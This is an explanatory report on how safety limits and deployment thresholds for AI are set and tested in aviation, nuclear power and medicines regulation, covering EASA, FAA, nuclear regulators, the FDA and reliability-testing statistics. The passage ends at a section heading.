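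Carvell and colleagues describe two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon repeatedly adjusts planned routes and levels until it finds a safe and efficient combination. Neither is a neural network. Instructors can trace a bad decision by Hawk to a particular rule, which would be much harder with a neural network.

Passing this exam would not qualify an agent to control real aircraft. The exam covers fictional airspace and leaves out radio communication, and human trainees need much more training after it. The project's next step towards real traffic is a live shadow trial, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists among its aims. In this trial, an agent receives live data and proposes instructions that nobody sends to the pilots, so researchers can count its mistakes without affecting any flights.

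## How is a limit on harm turned into a limit on one component?

A shadow trial can measure how many mistakes an AI controller makes, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. Engineers usually start with a limit on deaths or accidents, divide it among the possible causes, and allow for the safeguards that would catch each failure. The result is the highest failure rate that a single component may have.

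### Where the limits come from

| Limit | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for a UK worker | Tolerable up to 1 in 1,000 a year | Guidance |
| Risk of death for a member of the UK public | Tolerable up to 1 in 10,000 a year | Guidance |
| "Broadly acceptable" risk for either | Below 1 in a million a year | Guidance |
| UK nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people | At most 1 in 100,000 a year, ideally 1 in 10 million | Regulator's policy, under revision |
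| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 100,000 for new designs | International guidance |
| Large release of radioactivity from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 a year | International guidance |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Guidance on a legal requirement |
| Accident to which European air traffic management directly contributes | 1.55 in 100 million per flight hour | Older EUROCONTROL requirement |

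Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its first figures in a 1988 report on nuclear power stations and compared them with risks people already lived with. Each year, the most exposed workers in dangerous industries such as mining had about a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, and the average risk of dying in a traffic accident was about 1 in 10,000. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three regions of risk (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable) to the report's 1992 edition. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry, although HSE had cautioned that precisely the same limits would not apply to every risk.

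Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how companies use these figures. One easy mistake is to apply the whole limit to a single hazard. The figures are limits on a person's total risk, so ten hazards at 1 in 10,000 each would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

For reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal in 1986 that accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for reactor accidents was 5 in 10 million a year. NRC staff later estimated that someone living within a mile would have about a 3% chance of dying soon after a large early release, one that happens before people can evacuate. Limiting such releases to 1 in 100,000 a year keeps the neighbour's risk at about 3 in 10 million a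 year, below the limit.

The aviation figure also comes from dividing up a total. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a rate of one per billion hours. The law requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable", and the number comes from guidance.

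EUROCONTROL chose its air traffic figure in 2001 so that accidents would not increase as traffic grew. The European rules that have applied since 2020 instead require air traffic service providers to set safety criteria for each change they make.

IEC 61508, a voluntary international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of failure limits for components. A protective function that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at level 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4, with a factor of ten between levels. For functions that work continuously, the limit on the chance of failure per hour runs from 1 in 100,000 at level 1 to 1 in 100 million at level 4. At each level, the per-hour limit is 10,000 times smaller than the per-demand limit, and 10,000 is roughly the number of hours in a year.

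Very few of these numbers are legally binding. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes nine numerical targets for nuclear sites, and only the limits on radiation dose are law. ONR does not use this framework for security, because numerical estimates of risk do not suit attacks planned by an intelligent adversary. There is therefore no accident limit from which to derive a limit for an AI system that looks for intruders.

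### Reducing risk below the limit

Even after meeting a numerical limit, an operator must under British law reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This duty applies even to risks in the broadly acceptable region. The operator may refuse a safety improvement only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten, which came from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor.

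Suppose a second monitoring system would cut the chance of a £10 billion accident from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The expected saving is £100,000 a year, or £4 million over 40 years. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £4 million, but with a factor of ten, the operator would have to install the system unless it cost more than £40 million.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear sector has become too cautious in applying these ideas. Its example is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the radiation dose that a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. This comparison shows that the target is strict, but whether a particular reduction is worth making still depends on its cost. The government is keeping the framework and the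 legal dose limits, and planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September. ONR expects to publish its revised assessment principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

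The United States may go further by dropping the rule that exposures must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR regards as essentially the same test as ALARP. An NRC proposal would remove this rule but keep the dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

### Why medicine has no single limit

Drug regulators set no general limit on how many patients a medicine may harm. They weigh benefit against risk for each drug and each group of patients. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in nearly 1% of patients. The FDA approved it in 1989 for people whom other drugs had not helped, provided they had regular blood tests. In 1999, the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. That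 risk was about a hundred times smaller than clozapine's, but the infants were healthy and the infection rarely killed children in the United States.

How much risk is tolerable also depends on who benefits. A patient who risks side effects may get better, whereas a reactor's neighbours bear a risk for electricity that millions of people use. Patients gain nothing from a mutagenic impurity, which may be why regulators do set a fixed limit for those impurities. For a model that predicts side effects, the tolerable error rate depends on the disease and on the other treatments available.

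### From an accident limit to one model output

As an illustration, suppose an air traffic service may contribute to at most one accident in 100 million flight hours. Ten kinds of hazard, such as a missed conflict or a wrong altitude, could lead to an accident. The designers divide the limit equally among them, so each may contribute to at most one accident in a billion flight hours.

Most missed conflicts do not end in an accident, because controllers, conflict alerts and on-board equipment together stop 999 in every 1,000. Missed conflicts can therefore be a thousand times as frequent as the accidents they cause, or one in a million flight hours. If a model makes ten forecasts per flight hour, no more than one forecast in 10 million may hide a conflict:

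p = L / (h × b × n) = 10⁻⁸ / (10 × 0.001 × 10) = 10⁻⁷

Here L is the accident limit, h is the number of hazards that share it, b is the fraction of hazards that get past the barriers, and n is the number of outputs per flight hour. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest rate of dangerous errors per output |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10 million |
| An extra barrier stops 9 in 10 of the remaining hazards | 1 in 1 million |
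| The service loses a barrier that stopped 9 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% of the model's dangerous errors also defeat every barrier | 1 in 110 million |
| No barriers work | 1 in 10 billion |
| The model makes 100 forecasts an hour | 1 in 100 million |

The shared failures in the fourth row could come from a radar fault that misleads the model, the controller and the conflict alert together. Even at 1%, these failures make the limit 11 times as strict. The effect is the same if the barriers are out of service 1% of the time while the model keeps running, but an operator who knows about an outage can restrict traffic or stop using the model.

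The limit covers only dangerous errors. If one error in 1,000 hides a conflict and the others cause needless turns or have no effect, the model's total error rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

The result is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the barriers stop 990 hazards in 1,000 instead of the assumed 999, the model's limit should be ten times as strict. Designers also have to avoid relying on the same controller to catch errors from many tools, because a controller busy with one problem is less likely to notice another.

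### Why software gets an assurance level

Many industries simplify this calculation with a matrix of severity against probability. The worse the effect of a failure, the less often it may happen. Guidance for large aircraft gives these limits and the matching levels for software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
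| Major: much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

A matrix is simple to use, but an engineer can easily misuse it by splitting one failure into several. A hazardous failure with a probability of 1 in 2 million exceeds its limit. If the engineer lists it as ten separate failures of 1 in 20 million each, all ten pass, although the aircraft is no safer.

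The software level is an assurance level rather than a failure probability. It sets how rigorously developers must build and check a program. Engineers can estimate a failure rate for hardware by testing many parts, because parts wear out at random. Software instead fails whenever a particular input triggers a mistake in it, as the NATS flight-planning software did in 2023. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that input arrives, which nobody knows in advance. Testing for a rate of 1 in a billion per hour is also impractical, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

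EASA explains that, for these reasons, aviation safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of software itself. Their calculations cover hardware failures and bad input data, and they rely on disciplined development to make software mistakes unlikely enough. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Passing all these checks does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

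### The European climb-rate network

EUROCONTROL's neural network for climb and descent rates went through a similar process. Engineers listed the ways it could fail, traced how each failure could make EUROCONTROL's services late, wrong or unavailable, and wrote 18 requirements. One applies software assurance level 4, the least demanding of the four levels for air traffic software. Others require an alarm if a prediction takes too long, a validity check on predictions, and the older calculation as a fallback. The case that EASA published doesn't give the network a failure probability or a share of an accident limit.

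This is reasonable for a tool whose output passes through many further steps before it influences a decision about a flight. At 300 million trajectories a day, even a failure rate of one in a million would produce 300 bad ones, so the service has to tolerate individual errors. However, the process that runs the network is mission-critical, because the whole flow-management system fails if it does. The low assurance level presumably reflects the small risk of a collision, not the delays that such a failure could cause.

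The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights cannot occur. EUROCONTROL argues that testing would reveal any design fault that caused them. But a learned model's errors often cluster, because unusual weather or an unfamiliar aircraft type can affect many flights. A validity check would catch an impossible climb rate but might accept one that is wrong but plausible. EUROCONTROL had not yet investigated how the network handles abnormal data, such as an unknown airport or aircraft type.

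Another case in EASA's paper does have numerical limits, but they aren't derived from an accident rate. EUROCONTROL designed a tool that shows controllers how far apart landing aircraft should be to avoid the turbulent wake of the one ahead. A strong headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so the usual fixed distances make the time between landings longer than necessary. The tool uses machine learning to convert a safe time gap into a distance for the current wind.

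The tool's limits come from the time gaps that the fixed distances produce in light wind. With aircraft at the distance the tool shows, at most 50% of pairs may have a gap shorter than the old median, 10% a gap shorter than the old 10th percentile, and 1% a gap shorter than the old 1st percentile. For example, if 1% of pairs used to be less than 80 seconds apart, no more than 1% may be that close with the tool. A short gap is not an accident, so the 1% limit isn't directly comparable to 1 in a billion, and the old rule allowed just as many short gaps. This "as safe as before" approach avoids a long chain of estimates, but it keeps whatever risk the old rule had. Where there is too little data to show that the model meets the limits, such as for a rare aircraft type, the tool uses a conservative calculation without machine learning.

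### Why the method fits learned models badly

With conventional software, developers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a reviewer can read that code. EUROCONTROL's network has about half a million adjustable numbers, judging by the sizes of its layers, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much either, because a single prediction can run nearly all of it. A network can also be wrong even if its programmers made no mistakes.

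A learned model therefore needs a measured error rate as well as a careful development process. EASA outlines how to convert that rate into a failure probability. Developers define the dangerous errors, measure how often they occur in the data used to build the model, and add a margin for worse performance on new data. They then account for any later software that corrects or rejects bad outputs. If a model makes dangerous errors in 0.5% of cases and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, developers should plan for 0.7%. A check that catches nine in ten of those errors would leave 0.07%, which is still 7,000 times the limit of one in 10 million in the air traffic example.

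EASA notes that these error rates are averages. If a rare aircraft type made up 0.5% of flights and the model failed on 10% of those flights, that type would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, but its passengers would face a far greater risk than the average. EASA also acknowledges that connecting a model's error probabilities to a safety analysis needs further research. The National Academies warn that existing risk-management techniques may not be sufficient when machine learning is part of a safety system. EASA will at first accept learned components only at the less demanding assurance levels, because there is little operating experience and some methods of demonstrating compliance are still missing.

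## What must be shown before AI is used in these sectors?

A deployment threshold is the standard of performance and evidence that a system must meet before anyone may use it. EASA's early limit on learned components is one example. Nuclear and medicines regulators have also begun to explain what they would accept, though mostly in drafts and discussion papers. None of these documents gives a single maximum error rate for AI. The regulators ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm and when people are less likely to catch it.

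### Authority and severity in aviation

EASA first asks how much authority the AI has. Its 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, describes levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) added a level 0 in a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Make decisions without it |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Decide and act |
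| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Decide and act |
| 2A | Carries out tasks towards a person's goal, such as preparing an aircraft for landing | Oversee it and can override any action |
| 2B | Shares goals and divides tasks with a person, like a virtual co-pilot | Oversee it and can override any action |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitor remotely and step in only for safety |
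| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing during the operation |

A level 1 tool that shows a pilot the wrong altitude could contribute to a crash, while a level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs might do little harm. Because these levels don't measure danger, EASA also applies the usual assurance levels. In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept no learned component at aircraft levels A or B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. For air traffic software, it excluded the two most demanding of the four levels. If a model learns without labelled examples, EASA would accept it only at the least demanding level, which is D for aircraft and 4 for air traffic. EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network, at air traffic level 4, is well within these limits.

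The exclusion applies to the learned component, so a neural network can still be part of a more critical system. If a catastrophe would happen only when two independent components both failed, standard aircraft practice allows one to be at level A and the other at level C. The network could then be the level C component, paired with a conventional level A component. But EASA does not let developers lower the level again by dividing the learned component into smaller parts.

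Issue 02 also requires that AI expose people, property and critical infrastructure to no more risk than an equivalent traditional system would. This requirement is strict because the traditional system must already meet aviation's numerical limits. If the limit for a failure is one in a billion flight hours, a neural network that takes over the function must meet the same limit.

Sometimes no equivalent system exists, because engineers want machine learning for tasks that conventional methods handle badly, such as detecting obstacles in poor visibility. The developer would then have to show directly that the system meets the accident limit.

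EASA asks developers to show that a model is good enough through a process called learning assurance. Developers define the operational design domain, show that their data cover it, and estimate how much worse the model will perform on new data. They then check the version that will run in service, because converting a model to run on an aircraft's smaller computers can change its outputs.

### Will EASA keep the exclusion?

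EASA has published two further proposals since 2024. It released the first, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 as part of its response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first stage of a two-stage proposal. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. The second, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, followed in June 2026. It covers level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

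Neither EASA's summary of the first proposal nor its announcement of the second mentions lifting the exclusion, but the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that Issue 03 includes an idea called net safety benefit. Under this idea, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. If EASA adopts the idea, a component that would have needed level B might qualify at level C and so fall outside the 2024 exclusion.

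The line between B and C has some technical basis. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites successful demonstrations of ordinary assurance methods up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, but considers standard checking methods insufficient at higher levels. A net safety benefit would not solve this problem, because a system can save lives on average even if its developers cannot show that a particular failure is rare enough.

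### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that the FAA starts with individual projects, while EASA starts with general guidance. They add that the FAA wants developers to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, to begin with low-risk uses, and to deploy models that no longer learn in service.

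Their main example is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network's purpose, domain, training data and test results, then agreed with the FAA on what would count as proof of compliance. The tool is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision.

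This was a sensible first case because the old algorithm could presumably supply a correct answer for any test, and a poor recommendation would usually just waste fuel. For the same reasons, it offers little guidance on how to approve a network that has no such reference and whose mistakes could kill people. Cofer works for Collins, so he has a stake in describing it as a success. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still found uncertainty about how to certify uses such as collision avoidance with confidence.

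European and American engineers are trying to write a single standard that both regulators can accept. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only fixed models trained on labelled examples and, for aircraft, only level C or below. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two organisations aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

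For air traffic control, the 2025 draft standard includes software at level 2, the second most demanding level. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would not initially accept software at that level. Unless either limit changes, a company could follow the standard in full and still have a product that EASA would reject.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence such as the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This is a fair criticism, since a team can follow a good process and still produce a model with a high error rate. But a regulator also needs evidence about the process, because tests of the finished model reveal only the errors that the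 test cases trigger. Records of how the team collected its data can show what the data lack, such as a rare aircraft type.

### Four regions of nuclear AI

In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure would affect safety or security and by how much the AI does without people.

| | AI informs human decisions | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
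|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time to correct faults, so the operator must keep the model up to date |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people must verify outputs thoroughly before acting | Region 4: the AI must work, or a more robust system must contain its failures |

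A tool that helps engineers design a safety system belongs in region 3. A mistake could be serious, but the engineers have months to find it. An AI that adjusted a reactor's protection limits during operation would be in region 4, because nobody could check each change in time. The regulators distinguish this from ordinary automation, such as a conventional protection system, which also acts by itself but follows fixed rules that engineers can examine in advance.

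CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC attach no numbers to the regions and stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of the three accepts a use of AI, the other two don't have to accept it. The paper is still a useful indication of what the regulators will ask. For example, no specific standard exists for an AI adviser in a control room, so the regulators would expect the operator to find the closest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify what they fail to cover, and add protection for those gaps.

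The regulators also repeat an old engineering principle that a system should use the simplest technology that will do the job. An operator may therefore have to explain why a task needs AI. If a fixed limit on seal pressure detects a failing pump as well as a neural network, the network adds ways to fail without improving safety. The regulators say that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

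### Three claims for a nuclear operator

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for ONR, recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. It considers when an operator can accept or work around an AI whose reliability is uncertain. The operator can make one of three claims, which depend to different degrees on the AI's error rate.

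The first claim is that failure is tolerable. An operator could make this claim for a pump monitor if the plant kept all its normal inspections and alarms, because a missed fault would leave the plant no worse off than before. The operator wouldn't need to know the monitor's error rate, but would need to trace every effect of a mistake. The claim would no longer hold if managers later used the monitor to justify inspecting the pumps less often.

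The second claim is that other parts of the system prevent the hazard. Most of the evidence then concerns those parts, but the AI's error rate still matters because they have to catch each mistake. Suppose AI mistakes may cause at most one accident in a million years, and a separate protection system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the AI and the protection system fail independently, the AI may create a dangerous condition up to once in 100 years on average. That rate is much easier to support with evidence than once in a million years.

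The third claim is that the benefit outweighs the risk. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI-controlled robot could spare the workers radiation exposure but might damage the cabinet. Suppose ten workers each receive 2 millisieverts a year from the task, or 20 in total. If a breach would give people a combined dose of 200 millisieverts and the robot has a 1% chance of causing one each year, the expected dose from a breach is 2 millisieverts a year. The robot would give a lower expected dose than the workers receive now as long as the annual chance of a breach stayed below 10%.

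An operator can therefore make this claim while quite unsure of the robot's failure rate, as long as the upper limit is well below 10%. However, the calculation treats all doses alike. If a breach would expose people outside the plant, using the robot would shift risk from workers, who agreed to some, to neighbours, who did not. The ALARP duty would still apply.

Adelard's report mostly covers models that stop learning before deployment. If a model kept learning in service, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The draft aviation standard and the FAA's first approvals are also limited to models that stop learning before deployment.

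### The FDA's seven steps

A company can use AI to rank a million molecules without a regulator's permission. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, excludes drug discovery. It applies when a company uses a model's output to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

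One of the FDA's examples is a trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants a model to pick out participants at low risk, who could go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The guidance has seven steps, which would apply to this trial as follows:

1. State the question, which is who can safely go home.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model predicts and whether anyone will use other evidence to make the decision.
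3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible enough for this use, including which data and performance measures to use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA does not assign a number to either. In the trial, both are high because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant who has a severe reaction at home may not get treatment in time. If the evidence in step 7 is too weak, the company can test more rigorously, change the model or limit its use. It can also reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine each participant before discharge.

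Independent evidence of this kind works like an extra barrier in the air traffic example, so the company can tolerate more errors from the model.

The FDA's second example is a model that uses images to check how much liquid is in each vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch before release. The model therefore has less influence than the one in the trial.

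How much that sample helps depends on how widespread the error is. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each large batch. If the model has overlooked a fault that left 10% of the vials underfilled, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are underfilled, the chance drops to 18%. Release testing therefore detects widespread errors well but often misses isolated ones, which may be the kind a model is most likely to make.

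In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, good data records, and performance checks proportionate to the risk. The principles are compatible with the seven steps but too general for deciding borderline cases.

### Europe's draft rules for making medicines

The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published for consultation in July 2025, would add rules on AI to the EU's standards for manufacturing medicines. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, companies could use only models that are fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. They should not use generative AI or large language models for these tasks. Such models could help with less critical work if a qualified person was responsible for checking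 that the output was suitable.

Under a rule headed "No decrease", a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 90% of cracked vials, for example, the model must find at least 90% too. A manufacturer that has never measured its inspectors' performance would have to do so first, and may find that they perform worse than assumed.

The draft excludes generative models for a practical reason. A manufacturer can test a crack detector against a list of defects, but a language model can produce an almost endless variety of answers to differently worded requests. A blanket exclusion may still be too broad, because a manufacturer could test a language model that only chose between "cracked" and "intact" in the same way as any other classifier. European regulators were reconsidering the draft in 2026, so the final wording may differ.

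### How the three sectors compare

| | Aviation | Nuclear | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the evidence needed | Severity of failure and authority of the AI | Significance of failure and autonomy of the AI | Influence of the model and consequence of a wrong decision |
| Main test | No more risk than an equivalent traditional system | Failure is tolerable, contained or outweighed by the benefit | Adequate for the stated use; in EU manufacturing, no worse than the old process |
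| Restricted uses | Learned components at the highest assurance levels, under EASA's 2024 paper | No general ban, but the most severe failures would be very hard to justify | Generative models in critical manufacturing, under the draft EU annex |
| Status of the documents | Concept papers, proposals and a draft standard | Discussion paper and consultants' report | FDA draft guidance (2025), joint principles (2026) and a draft EU annex (2025) |

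The first row is nearly the same in all three sectors, which suggests that their regulators see the problem similarly. They differ more on what to compare the AI with. Aviation and EU manufacturing compare it with the existing system, while the FDA compares it with what a particular decision requires. A British nuclear operator has both numerical targets and a duty to reduce risk further.

### A fixed target or a comparison with current practice?

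Some people think AI should have to meet a fixed safety target, whatever it replaces. Aviation is a weaker precedent for this than it looks, because its numerical limits do not cover the reliability of software itself. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems, and finds that AI regulation lacks such limits.

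There are better reasons to want a fixed target. Current practice may be poor, and an AI that matches it would make a bad standard permanent. Small losses can also accumulate. If each new system may be up to 10% worse than the last because tests cannot detect a difference that small, five replacements could raise the error rate by 61%. Comparing error rates also leaves out how often people will use the new system. A model with the same error rate as a human inspector will make ten times as many errors if it makes ten times as many decisions. A fixed limit on total harm would account for this.

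Supporters of comparison reply that rejecting an AI system leaves the risks of the old process in place. Suppose inspectors miss 10% of cracked vials, a model misses 4%, and the target is 1%. Rejecting the model because it falls short of the target would let through six more of every hundred cracked vials. A comparison also needs fewer assumptions. A company can give the model and the inspectors the same vials and count the mistakes, whereas a limit derived from an accident rate depends on estimates of every barrier between a mistake and an accident.

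The two standards conflict less often than this argument suggests. An AI can beat current practice and still miss a fixed target only if current practice misses the target too. Aircraft systems normally meet their targets, so an AI that is at least as safe would normally meet them too. The hard cases are tasks that people do badly, such as long hours of visual inspection. For these tasks, a regulator could reasonably allow, for a limited period, a model that does better than people but misses the target, while requiring the company to work towards it.

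Comparing track records is least useful for rare disasters. If a protection system has worked every time a reactor needed it, engineers have no failures to count. A neural network that has also never failed might be just as safe or a thousand times more likely to fail.

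## Can testing prove that a model is reliable enough?

With enough tests, engineers could tell a safe neural network from one that is a thousand times more likely to fail. The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, and the strictest limits in aviation would require more tests than anyone can run.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a model with rate p would complete it with probability of only 1 − C. That gives

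n ≈ ln(1 / (1 − C)) / p

At 99% confidence, the top of this fraction is 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Missing 1 in 1,000 cracked vials | 4,600 cracked vials |
| 1 in 10,000 demands on a protection system | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million forecasts, as in the air traffic example | 46 million forecasts |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years |

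The first row counts only cracked vials, because a model can't miss a crack in an intact vial. If one vial in 1,000 has a crack, a manufacturer would have to collect 4.6 million vials to get enough cracked ones, or crack some deliberately.

A single failure during the test in the second row would raise the number of demands required from 46,000 to about 66,000. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing all 46,000, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 63% chance. Developers therefore need a model far better than the limit to have a good chance of showing that it meets the limit.

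### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

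They also examined two ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The real figure might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not show the difference. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

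Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, there is only an even chance of 1,000 more.

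A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a company's first five products all met a very strict target, and the observer had no earlier opinion of its methods, the same kind of reasoning gives the sixth a 6 in 7 chance of meeting it. Combining a good record with a long test supports a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was not dramatic.

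According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

Some engineers concluded that nobody should attach probabilities to software mistakes. Others used the 1993 arguments to defend aviation's practice of checking how developers work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed with both groups. They replied that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that it is useful to learn that the evidence supports only limited confidence. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since a protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic system allow very different tests.

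### What learned models add

Tests of a learned model must include the same kinds of cases it will meet in use, in the same proportions. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 cases in ordinary weather and once in 100 in freezing fog. If fog makes up 0.1% of the tests, the measured failure rate is about 1 in 50,000. At an airport where fog makes up 1% of cases, the same model fails about once in 9,000 cases.

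Conditions can also change after the tests. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, when the original data no longer represent what the model receives, from model drift, when the model no longer represents the process it describes. In their example, a camera system detects fires in a plant's auxiliary building, and the operator wants to use it in a room of safety equipment. The system's record in the first building is little evidence of how it would perform in the second.

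Retraining a model restarts the count of test cases. This is partly true of conventional software too, since a bad repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. But a programmer can often show which parts of the program a repair affects, whereas retraining may change every number in a network. A model that handles 1,000 cases a day needs 46 days to complete a test of 46,000 cases, so a team that retrains it every month will never finish. Keeping NET-VISA fixed for a year or longer therefore also gives its operators time to build up a record.

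The three nuclear regulators concluded in 2024 that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They also said that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. This second claim is too broad for a small model with a modest reliability target, since 4,600 representative tests can support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000. It is much more convincing for a model that handles varied inputs and must almost never fail.

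### Can developers estimate the failure rate from the error on new data?

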